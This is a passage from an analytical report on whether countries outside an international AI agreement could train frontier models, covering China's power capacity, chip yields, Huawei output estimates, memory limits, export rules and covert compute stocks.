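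Growth has slowed a little since then. China's total generating capacity reached 4,160 GW at the end of October 2026, up 10.9% in a year (每日经济新闻, *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%*, 2026). It grew 16.1% in 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The average power plant ran for 312 fewer hours in 2025 than in 2024. The drop could partly reflect spare capacity, but the average also falls as the share of solar and wind grows, because they run for fewer hours than coal plants.

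Data centres account for a small part of China's electricity demand. Estimates cited in Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* put their use at 100 to 200 TWh in 2025 and at up to 600 TWh by 2030. The power plants China added in 2025 would generate about 950 TWh a year if they ran at a fifth of their rated output.

Getting the power to one site is harder than generating it. A data centre runs at night, so one supplied by solar plants also needs storage or a connection to other sources. Its demand also rises and falls sharply because thousands of chips start and stop together. Meta saw swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3, which strained the grid, and a less efficient cluster would cause larger ones. Data centres also take time to build, about two years on average at Horinger from the start of the shell to full operation.

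### Electricity subsidies

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese local governments had increased subsidies that cut electricity bills by up to half for some of the country's largest data centres. Reuters' *China Offers Tech Giants Cheap Power to Boost Domestic AI Chips* (2025), which relayed the report, named ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the companies the governments wanted to help. The provinces included Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, according to Wccftech, and only data centres with domestic chips qualified. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) links the subsidies to Beijing's ban on certain Nvidia chips that September, which left companies with less efficient hardware.

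These articles all rely on the Financial Times, which cited people familiar with the matter, so they don't confirm one another. The size of the subsidy still makes sense. The Financial Times put Chinese chips at 30 to 50% less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20, so they use 1.4 to 2 times as much electricity for the same work. Halving the price of electricity would offset the extra use.

The subsidy makes much less difference to a training budget. In the worked budget, halving the 6-cent electricity price that Huawei's customer pays lowers the total cost penalty only from 1.7 to 1.6. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) interprets the policy as an attempt to use China's cheap and abundant power, one of its few advantages over the United States in AI infrastructure.

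### Can abundant power replace better chips?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks China can make up for older chips by using more of them. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that training divides well among many chips and that China has plenty of energy and fully powered data centres standing empty, so it could "gang up more chips, even if they're 7nm". On this view, performance per watt hardly matters to a country with almost free electricity. SemiAnalysis took a similar position on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 in 2025, and Tom's Hardware thought customers would barely care about its power use if Huawei could deliver enough systems with good software.

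Huang sells chips and wants permission to sell them in China, and this argument makes export controls look pointless. He was also imprecise in describing 7 nm chips as "essentially Hopper", the generation of the H100. The Ascend 910C reaches 79% of the H100's peak performance, but it needs two large dies to the H100's one.

Dwarkesh Patel mainly replied that China can't make enough 7 nm chips or fast enough memory to use all that power. McGuire and Epoch AI also see production as the limit. Huang answered that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, well above Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 for 2025. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, thezvi complained that Huang was making conflicting claims, that Nvidia's chips are far better than China's and that China already makes all the chips it needs.

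Patel's reply is the stronger argument, because extra electricity can make up for poor efficiency but does little for a developer with too few chips. The H100 module draws twice as much power as the H100 card but is only 1.3 times as fast. A country with unlimited electricity and a fixed number of chips could therefore speed them up only a little.

Huang is right that power is unlikely to stop China. Berg and Ho estimated that an American national project with chips equal to 27 million H100s would need 7.4 GW, and that new gas plants planned for 2027 could supply it. At Horinger's 2.1 kW per H100e, the same computing power would need about 57 GW, roughly half of what China's 2025 additions would supply on the assumption above. No single site could draw that much, but Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. A smaller country outside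 an agreement might not have that much spare power.

More power also wouldn't fix the weak software that hampered DeepSeek's training run. Partly because of such software, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them and accept a cost penalty when they can't.

### How long a run is worth continuing

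Running the same chips for longer needs no extra factories or power plants. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argued that this has a limit, because a developer who waits can buy better chips. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline T, and starts training at time S. If the computation a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, then

```
computation done by the deadline = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)
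best length of run (T − S)       = 1/g
```

A developer that starts training later gets better hardware but has less time to train before a fixed deadline. If the computation that hardware provides per dollar per year grows at a rate g, a run of length 1/g gives the most computation for a given budget. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that g was 0.281 a year, which gives a run of 3.6 years. Improvements in training methods make the best run shorter, because a developer usually has to choose a method at the start.

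| What keeps improving | Combined improvement per year | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware (2022 estimate) | 1.3 times | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and methods (2022 estimate) | 2.3 times | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, methods and budgets (2022 estimate) | 6.4 times | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and methods (newer estimate) | 4.1 times | 8.6 months |
| Hardware, with methods improving 30% a year | 1.8 times | 21 months |
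| Nothing | none | no limit |

The newer estimate is from Epoch AI, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI also found that frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and would reach the limit around 2027. The 30% row uses a lower estimate of progress in methods, discussed below.

The longest worthwhile training run depends on competition. Sevilla and colleagues assume that many companies start runs at different times, and that those who train for too long lose to rivals who started later with better chips. If an agreement froze the leading companies, nobody would overtake an outside actor during a long run. The actor might still gain by waiting, but the gain would depend on how fast its own chips and methods improved. If the freeze also slowed the flow of new methods, the longest worthwhile run would grow from under nine months towards two years or more.

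The same rule holds for an actor that wants to finish a fixed amount of training as soon as possible. It should start at once if the run would take less than 1/g, and otherwise wait until it would. An actor with as many chips as a leading company, each a fifth as fast, would need 15 months for a run that takes the leader three. At the newer estimate of progress, it would finish soonest by waiting 4.8 months and then training for 8.6, finishing in month 13.4. If methods improve by only 30% a year, it should start immediately and finish in month 15. At the newer estimate, waiting saves less than two months on this run, but it would save more than ten on a run that would otherwise take 30 months.

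A longer run also needs a smaller cluster. If the Ascend run in the worked budget took 450 days instead of 90, it would need 47,000 chips, about 76 MW and $1.8 billion up front, a fifth of the original figures. It would use the same amount of electricity, but at the higher failure rate the cluster would stop about every 38 minutes instead of every 8. A smaller site is also easier to hide, although it would have to stay hidden for five times as long.

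Long runs are riskier because a developer who discovers a bad design choice after a year has lost more than one who discovers it after a month. Sevilla and colleagues mention errors that force developers to throw away half-finished runs as a reason to expect shorter runs in practice.

### Better training methods

Developers also learn to get the same result from less computation. According to a widely quoted estimate from Epoch AI, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, the time needed to recover a penalty is

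```
months = 8 × log₂(penalty)
fivefold penalty: 8 × 2.32 = 19 months
```

Algorithmic progress helps an outside actor most when the actor's target is fixed and the methods are public. If a model needed 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, an equally good one trained 19 months from now would need 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about what OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4 on 7 nm chips. The actor would reach today's level about a year and a half late, without matching today's hardware.

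Better methods don't help an actor catch a moving frontier, because the leaders use them too. If the leaders' training runs also kept growing fivefold a year, they would be about 12 times as large after 19 months. A freeze would remove that growth, but it might also cut off new methods, many of which come from the leading companies. The outside actor would then have to find improvements itself, which also requires chips for experiments.

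The eight-month figure may also be too optimistic. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay by a writer with no experience of training language models, draws on research by Gundlach and colleagues to argue that the figure largely reflects how Epoch AI measured progress. Around 2018, developers switched to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over older designs grows with model size, so as models got larger, Epoch AI's method kept recording new progress from that one change. The essay estimates that, apart from the Transformer, better core methods have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

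The difference between the two rates is large:

| Penalty to recover | Compute halves every 8 months | Methods improve 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 6 months | 2 years |
| 2.3 | 10 months | 3.2 years |
| 5 | 19 months | 6.1 years |

The 30% figure leaves out some gains, including better training data and methods for handling long texts. Epoch AI now uses an improvement of 3 times a year, with a range of 2 to 6. Rates in that range would make up for a fivefold penalty in 11 to 28 months.

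A small experiment suggests a rate between the two. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and the recent open-source project nanochat matches it on one set of tests for $73, about 600 times less. The essay roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better core methods, 2.5 to tuning the software for particular chips and 8 to better data. Without the cheaper hardware, which an outside actor can't count on, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or a halving of cost about every 13 months. At that rate, a fivefold penalty would take about two and a half years to recover. Tuning done for Nvidia's chips would also be of little use on Huawei's Ascend chips, so an actor using those would have to redo that work.

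## How much computing power older nodes can supply

Money, electricity and better methods help only a developer who can get enough chips. In the worked budget, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needed 73,500 Blackwell chips or 235,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, so the Blackwell cluster would take a little over 1% of a year's output. Huawei should make about 430,000 910Cs that year, and the Ascend cluster would take more than half of them. A large state could find the $5.0 billion for the hardware, but Huawei could not make enough 910Cs that year to fill a second order of the same size.

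### Computing power per wafer

A factory can process a limited number of wafers a month, so its total output depends on how much computing power it gets from each one. Die size, yield, the number of dies per chip and the chip's peak speed determine that amount.

Epoch AI puts each of the 910C's two dies at about 665 mm². The B200 also has two dies, each close to the largest a lithography machine can print, about 850 mm². Huawei lists the 910C's peak speed in 16-bit formats as 780 trillion FLOP/s, and Nvidia lists the B200's as 2,250 trillion. The calculation uses Morgan Stanley's 30% yield for the Ascend 910B in 2025 and a 70% yield for Blackwell, the middle of the range that IFP cites. A is the die area in mm², and the subtraction allows for incomplete dies at the round edge of a 300 mm wafer.

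```
dies per wafer = π × 150² / A − π × 300 / √(2A)

910C (7 nm):  80 dies × 30% = 24 working dies = 12 chips
              12 × 780 trillion   =  9.4 PFLOP/s per wafer
B200 (4 nm):  60 dies × 70% = 42 working dies = 21 chips
              21 × 2,250 trillion = 47 PFLOP/s per wafer
```

A wafer of B200s therefore supplies five times as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs, or ten times as much if the Nvidia buyer trains in FP8. Yield accounts for a factor of 2.3 in the fivefold gap. The scaling table in *Defying Moore* implies that 5 nm circuits are 1.8 times as dense as 7 nm ones, which leaves a factor of about 1.2 for clock speed and design.

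The yield is the least certain input. The gap between the two wafers would be a factor of 30 at a yield of 5%, the lowest reported for Ascend dies, and a factor of 2.2 at the 70% that Morgan Stanley expects SMIC to reach by 2027. The calculation also leaves out chips lost in packaging and assumes that SMIC's dies run as fast as the TSMC dies in most early 910Cs.

The next table adds the newest chips. For the Ascend 950DT, it uses the 910C's number of defects per square centimetre, which is generous because SMIC makes the 950 on a newer and harder process. For Rubin, it uses the B200's die size and yield.

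| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 7 nm | SMIC N+3 | 4 nm | 3 nm |
| Assumed yield | 30% | 48% | 70% | 70% |
| Working chips per wafer | 12 | 34 | 21 | 21 |
| PFLOP/s per wafer, 16-bit | 9.4 | 19 | 47 | 84 |
| PFLOP/s per wafer, FP8 if available | 9.4 | 35 | 95 | 370 |

Huawei doubled its 16-bit output per wafer by moving to smaller dies, even though each 950DT is slower than a 910C. A wafer of Nvidia's 3 nm chips still provides 4.5 times as much 16-bit performance and more than ten times as much FP8 performance.

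Even so, wafer supply does not stop Huawei from building one large cluster. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) conservatively estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At 12 chips a wafer, 235,000 910Cs need about 19,600 wafers, or about ten days of the 2026 capacity. If all of the 2026 capacity went to 910Cs, it would yield 8.6 million chips, or 6.8 million H100e. That is about 30% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia that year. Huawei will make far fewer, partly because SMIC also makes phone processors and partly because each Ascend needs memory.

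### Estimates of Chinese output

Published estimates of Huawei's production differ widely. The lowest is from the US Commerce Department, which said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, according to McGuire.

| Estimate | Date | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | Share of American computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 | – | – |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 with only Chinese HBM, over 5 million with unlimited HBM | – |
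| IFP | December 2025 | – | – | 1 to 4% of US output in 2025, 1 to 2% in 2026 |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | under 3% of Nvidia's output, falling to 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million | 5% of Nvidia's output in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | under 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 |

These figures come from different methods. Patel and colleagues started from the number of dies SMIC and TSMC could supply and then checked how many of them Huawei could pair with memory. McGuire assumed a number of chips and multiplied it by the performance on Huawei's published roadmap. Epoch AI added up each source of memory and worked out how many chips it could support. The median total of 1.5 million consists of:

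- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with slower memory that isn't HBM
- 430,000 910Cs with HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs with newly smuggled HBM

That total matches Huawei's target. According to Epoch AI, the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Those chips would supply only 880,000 H100e, one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's expected output, so the chip count makes Huawei look more competitive than it is.

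The disagreement over 2025 is largely about what counts as Chinese production. The 800,000 figures include dies made by TSMC and HBM made by Samsung. Without them, the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 could have been about right. The disagreement over 2026 is almost entirely about memory. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make fewer than a million chips without more foreign HBM, but over five million if it had enough HBM. Huawei exceeded the lower figure mainly by using other memory in half of its chips, so analysts who forecast a collapse underestimated how many chips it would make.

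IFP estimated that, without American exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026, depending on whether Blackwell's performance is measured in FP8 or FP4. China would therefore gain 2 to 5% as much as the United States, more than the 1 to 2% in the table. One reason may be that American companies sell many of their chips to other countries. Epoch AI's percentage is higher than IFP's partly because it leaves out other American designers. Google's chips alone added 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

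The case without exports stopped matching American policy on December 8, 2025, the day after IFP published its estimates, when the US government announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. The H200 is about as fast as the H100, so that shipment would supply more than three times as much computing power as Huawei's 2026 output. Nvidia was still preparing to export the H200 in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

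Chip output equal to a small share of America's can still be enough to train a frontier model. The 750,000 Ascends with HBM in Epoch AI's estimate have a combined 16-bit peak of about 510,000 PFLOP/s, nearly three times what the run in the worked budget needs. The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM could supply about 70% of what that run needs in BF16, or all of it in FP8. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would need 67,000 950DTs in BF16. A state that reserved its chips for one run could complete it, but would have fewer left for experiments and for running the finished model.

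It would also have to bring the chips together. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's data centre at Horinger will grow from 81,000 H100e to 141,000 by early 2028, which is still fewer than the about 186,000 needed for the 90-day run.

### Lithography, yield and memory

SMIC needs repeated exposures at 7 nm, which take up time on DUV machines that could otherwise process more wafers. Its densest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Rubin. Epoch AI expects the next process, N+4, to be only about 20% denser, and does not expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of 5 nm before 2030.

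China has bought DUV machines and other chipmaking tools in bulk. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) estimated that Huawei's network of factories would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. The paper also described two neighbouring SMIC factories linked by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. One was under American sanctions, but the other could import equipment as a maker of older chips. If these factories work as planned, China's wafer output should keep growing even though its transistors improve slowly.

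Epoch AI uses a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor to show how much die size affects yield. If 70% of those processors worked, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. About 18% of 910C dies would work, near the top of the 5 to 20% range reported for Ascends. The 70% is an assumption, but the difference in yield has given SMIC a commercial reason to make phone chips. Patel and colleagues say that SMIC gave Ascends a relatively low share of its capacity for this reason, and that with slightly better yields it could make several million Ascend dies while using less of that capacity. They also write that 20,000 wafers a month could supply millions of dies a month. That many wafers have room for only 1.6 million 910C dies a month even if every die works, so they probably meant millions a year.

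HBM was the tightest limit in 2026. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the cluster in the worked budget needs 1.9 million. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in all of 2026.

Huawei has avoided the shortage so far by using stockpiled HBM. China obtained about 13 million HBM stacks before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the deadline. The stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

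The forecasts for later years therefore depend on how fast Chinese companies learn to make HBM. CXMT could go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. On that path, and with no foreign HBM, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. The cause of the gap would change in the meantime:

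| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

Chinese factories would close much of the gap in memory, but the gap in chip performance would widen as Nvidia moved to newer nodes and larger packages. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

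If an agreement froze leading-edge production, China's absolute output would matter more than its share. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is about as much computing power as all the AI chips sold worldwide up to January 2026.

### Falling back to 14 nm

A country that can't make enough 7 nm chips could use its 14 nm factories. Chips at 14 nm need fewer repeated exposures, so the same DUV machines can process more wafers, and a larger share of the chips should work. Each chip is less powerful, but at SMIC's 7 nm yields, a 14 nm wafer may supply at least as much computing power as a 7 nm wafer.

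*Defying Moore* simulates a 12 nm chip called Galileo G5. A wafer has room for about 62 dies of that size, which would supply 26 PFLOP/s in FP16 at a 70% yield. A wafer of 7 nm 910Cs supplies 9.4 PFLOP/s at a 30% yield and 22 at 70%. A wafer of Nvidia's 12 nm V100s would supply only about 5.5 PFLOP/s even at a 70% yield. The appeal of 14 nm therefore depends on new designs that perform nearly as well as the simulated chip, and a good new design would improve 7 nm chips too.

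Memory supply is the stronger reason to consider 14 nm. Dongfang Suanxin's 14 nm DF1000 uses ordinary DRAM instead of HBM, which gives it a much larger supply to draw on. Patel and colleagues put CXMT's total production at a little over 250,000 wafers a month in 2025, and even at the end of 2026 only about a tenth of its capacity would go to HBM. According to Epoch AI, most of the machines needed to bond chips together are also outside the American controls. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

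The drawback is that the worked budget's run would need about 353,000 DF1000s, 50% more chips than it needs with 910Cs. Stacking can also lower the yield, so the extra wafers might not all produce extra chips.

### Chips already sold

The leading-edge chips already in use have far more computing power than any of these factories will add soon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total sold at more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the estimate to January 8, 2026, and reports that the chips need over 10 GW of power. If Nvidia sells 23 million H100e in 2026, as Epoch AI expects, the total will be at least 38 million by year's end, not counting other companies' sales that year. Huawei's output for the year is about 2% of that total.

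The database draws on company accounts, disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The database leaves out smaller designers and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. It also counts chips on delivery, which can be some time before they are running. These errors are too small to change the comparison with Huawei.

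This stock is spread unevenly, and licence locks in new chips would not affect it. According to Epoch AI, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. If those shares apply to the full 38 million H100e, China has 3.8 million and countries other than the United States and China have almost 7 million. The run in the worked budget would need 186,000 H100s, or 0.5% of the total.

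Any country outside an agreement could therefore start with leading-edge chips it already owns, and would face the older-node penalty only when those chips failed and it had to replace them. Estimates of how long the chips last range from one year to more than four, so the country might have a few years of good hardware while it built up its own production.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries. The United States moved to stop this with an interim rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping chips.

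The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the format:

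```
H100:  989 × 16   = 15,800     12,000,000 / 15,800 = about 760 chips
B200:  2,250 × 16 = 36,000     12,000,000 / 36,000 = about 330 chips
```

Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The threshold is far below what a frontier run needs, since 760 H100s training in FP16 at 35% utilisation would take about 12 years to do 10²⁶ FLOP. Data centres that already sold such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The stated consequence of not getting one is future export restrictions, which are a much stronger threat to a company that wants to buy more chips than to one that has all it needs. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying American customers.

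The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that the interval between major releases from Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, could grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing power. If computing power alone set the pace of releases, Moonshot would be getting at least half of its supply from abroad. But other factors also slow releases. Zhipu's 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and the new rule could delay it into 2027.

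The Moonshot estimate comes from unnamed sources and describes a complete loss of access, which the rule may not cause. It still suggests that a leading Chinese developer doesn't expect to replace its rented Nvidia chips quickly with domestic ones. Limited supply is one likely reason, since DeepSeek alone reportedly wants 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

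## Studies of developers outside an agreement

A developer outside an agreement might need only a few thousand older chips or hundreds of thousands, depending on how much training the agreement forbids. Two groups have designed agreements in detail and asked what an outside developer could do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants to halt progress at a low level of training compute, where the older-node penalty would do little to stop an outsider. The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, would let AI keep improving under supervision, so an outsider would have to match much more computing power.

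### MIRI's limits

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do it safely. The main rules on computing are:

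- Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site.
- The coalition tracks new chips as factories make them, so that none go to unmonitored sites.

The upper limit is about three times GPT-3's training compute and 0.2% of Grok 4's. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have exceeded it. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They also propose restricting research into better training methods. Otherwise, they calculate, the coalition would have to cut the minimum size of the clusters it monitors by two-thirds every year to keep the same level of protection.

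The cluster limit fits the upper training limit better than the lower one. At 35% utilisation, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could do

```
16 × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 0.35 = 5.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s
10²² FLOP takes about 3 weeks
10²⁴ FLOP takes about 5.7 years
```

Its owner could therefore pass the monitoring threshold within a month but would need almost six years to reach the ban threshold, or about three years if training in FP8.

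### The limits in older chips

The cluster limit is set in peak FLOP/s, so owners of older chips are allowed more of them. By FP16 peak, 16 H100s equal about 51 A100s or 127 V100s. The 7 nm A100s would draw about twice as much power as the H100s, and the 12 nm V100s nearly three times as much, though still only about 60 kW. The training limits convert in the same way. The next table assumes 90-day runs at 35% utilisation and the server power figures from the earlier budgets.

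| Training run | H100s | A100s | V100s | Power for the V100s, with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 4 | 12 | 29 | 14 kW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 370 | 1,200 | 2,900 | 1.4 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 37,000 | 118,000 | 294,000 | 143 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 186,000 | 589,000 | 1.5 million | 714 MW |

In every row, a developer needs about eight V100s to replace one H100. A 10²⁴ FLOP run would need 2,900 V100s, which would cost about $18 million in servers at the prices used earlier. A 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run would need 1.5 million, at a cost of almost $9 billion. Summit, the V100 supercomputer from 2019, could have done a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about ten days, but would have needed 13 years for a run the size of Grok 4's. Both times would be longer at the 20% utilisation that OpenAI reached when it trained GPT-3 on V100s.

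New chips would be just as easy to obtain at the lower scale. A 10²⁴ FLOP run needs about 470 Ascend 910Cs, which would take roughly 40 wafers at a 30% yield. SMIC could process that many in half an hour at its estimated 2026 capacity for 7 nm and below. A coalition that set limits this low would have to monitor old factories as closely as new ones.

Developers might not need to put the chips in one place. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised run, which linked AI chips in different locations, at about 0.1% of frontier scale. Taking Grok 4 as the frontier, that is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or half of MIRI's upper limit. The essay also cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

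### Whether a coalition needs every country

MIRI's governance team argues that an agreement could work without every country joining if its members control the chips and the factories. The United States and its allies hold most of the supply chain for advanced chips, so if they and China all joined, an outside country would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. It couldn't rent computing power from members either, because they would monitor their own data centres. Its existing chips would gradually break down and become obsolete.

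To discourage countries from staying outside, the team would also let members use the coalition's computers for approved work. Outsiders would face export controls, bans on selling their AI services to members and, if they pursued superintelligence, sabotage or destruction of their projects. A country that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help disable its large clusters.

Money alone would not get around these controls. Berg and Ho note that the Apollo programme took about 0.8% of American GDP at its peak. A country with a $2 trillion economy that spent the same share would have $16 billion a year. At the reported price of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, that would buy about 600,000 H100-equivalents, but only if someone would sell them.

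The argument is strongest for large runs. A country can't assemble 186,000 H100-equivalents without a big supplier or a big stock, and MIRI's team says that countries with many advanced chips must join the agreement. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the team's point about state-of-the-art hardware matters much less, since 12 nm chips are good enough. If the agreement stopped better chips and models from appearing, existing chips would also become obsolete more slowly, and an outsider's stock would shrink mainly through breakdowns.

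MIRI's team compares its plan with nuclear non-proliferation and cites North Korea, which faced crippling sanctions after leaving the treaty. But North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, so the example suggests that outsiders would be punished, not that they would fail. The team thinks a single superintelligence project could cause a catastrophe.

Scher and colleagues stress that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the world's total, and *The Closing Window* makes the same point. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives a rough upper bound on that number. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced, researchers can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They could probably trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could do 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, and a million V100s 3.4 × 10²⁶. No single actor is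 likely to hold all of them, so the actual risk is smaller. But if governments found 99.9% of those million chips and the remaining 1,000 were H100s in one cluster, that cluster could still do nearly three times MIRI's limit in 90 days.

Larger sites are also easier to detect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents as hard to hide and predicts that governments would locate large data centres within days or weeks. It also acknowledges that bringing chips under monitoring gets harder as the permitted cluster gets smaller. A 90-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at one site would need well over 100,000 H100-equivalents, while a 10²⁴ FLOP run would need fewer than 500.

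### The covert project in Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It presents its recommendation as a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The two countries keep training better models, but in data centres that both can inspect and under a shared ceiling that they raise together.

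The scenario also considers a case in which China cheats by running a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The world figure is plausible on current trends. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier forecast by the same team, projected 100 million by December 2027 and growth of 2.25 times a year. At that rate, the 38 million or more that companies will have sold by the end of 2026 would grow to a little over 190 million by the end of 2028.

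A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the main estimate from Plan A's supplement on covert projects. If the United States enforced the plan competently, a Chinese project that began diverting chips a year before the deal could hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power when the deal started, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the figure in the story, and doesn't account for the chance that the United States discovers the project later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) uses 1.5% for the share of chips that inspectors would fail to locate, just above the top of that range.

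The supplement's estimate covers chips that exist when the deal begins, so nearly all of the covert project's computing power comes from those chips. The plan puts inspectors in the chip factories, and Astral Codex Ten describes new chips as easy to control because so few companies can make them. Before the deal, however, Huawei's factories would need only about seven months to make 500,000 H100-equivalents at their expected 2026 output.

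The covert project is also modest compared with China's past chip smuggling and existing stock. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds that documented cases alone suggest nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, less than half of its median estimate of the true total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent estimates of China's stock, one based on supply and one on demand, both about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The covert project would use 18% of that stock, though a much smaller share by 2029 if the stock kept growing.

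The covert project avoids most of the older-node penalty by using existing chips. The next table shows what the same 500,000 H100-equivalents would require on different hardware.

| Hardware | Chips | Power, with cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (GB200 NVL72) | 198,000 | 440 MW |
| H100 | 500,000 | 710 MW |
| Ascend 910C | 634,000 | 1,020 MW |
| A100 | 1.6 million | 1,430 MW |
| V100 | 4.0 million | 1,920 MW |

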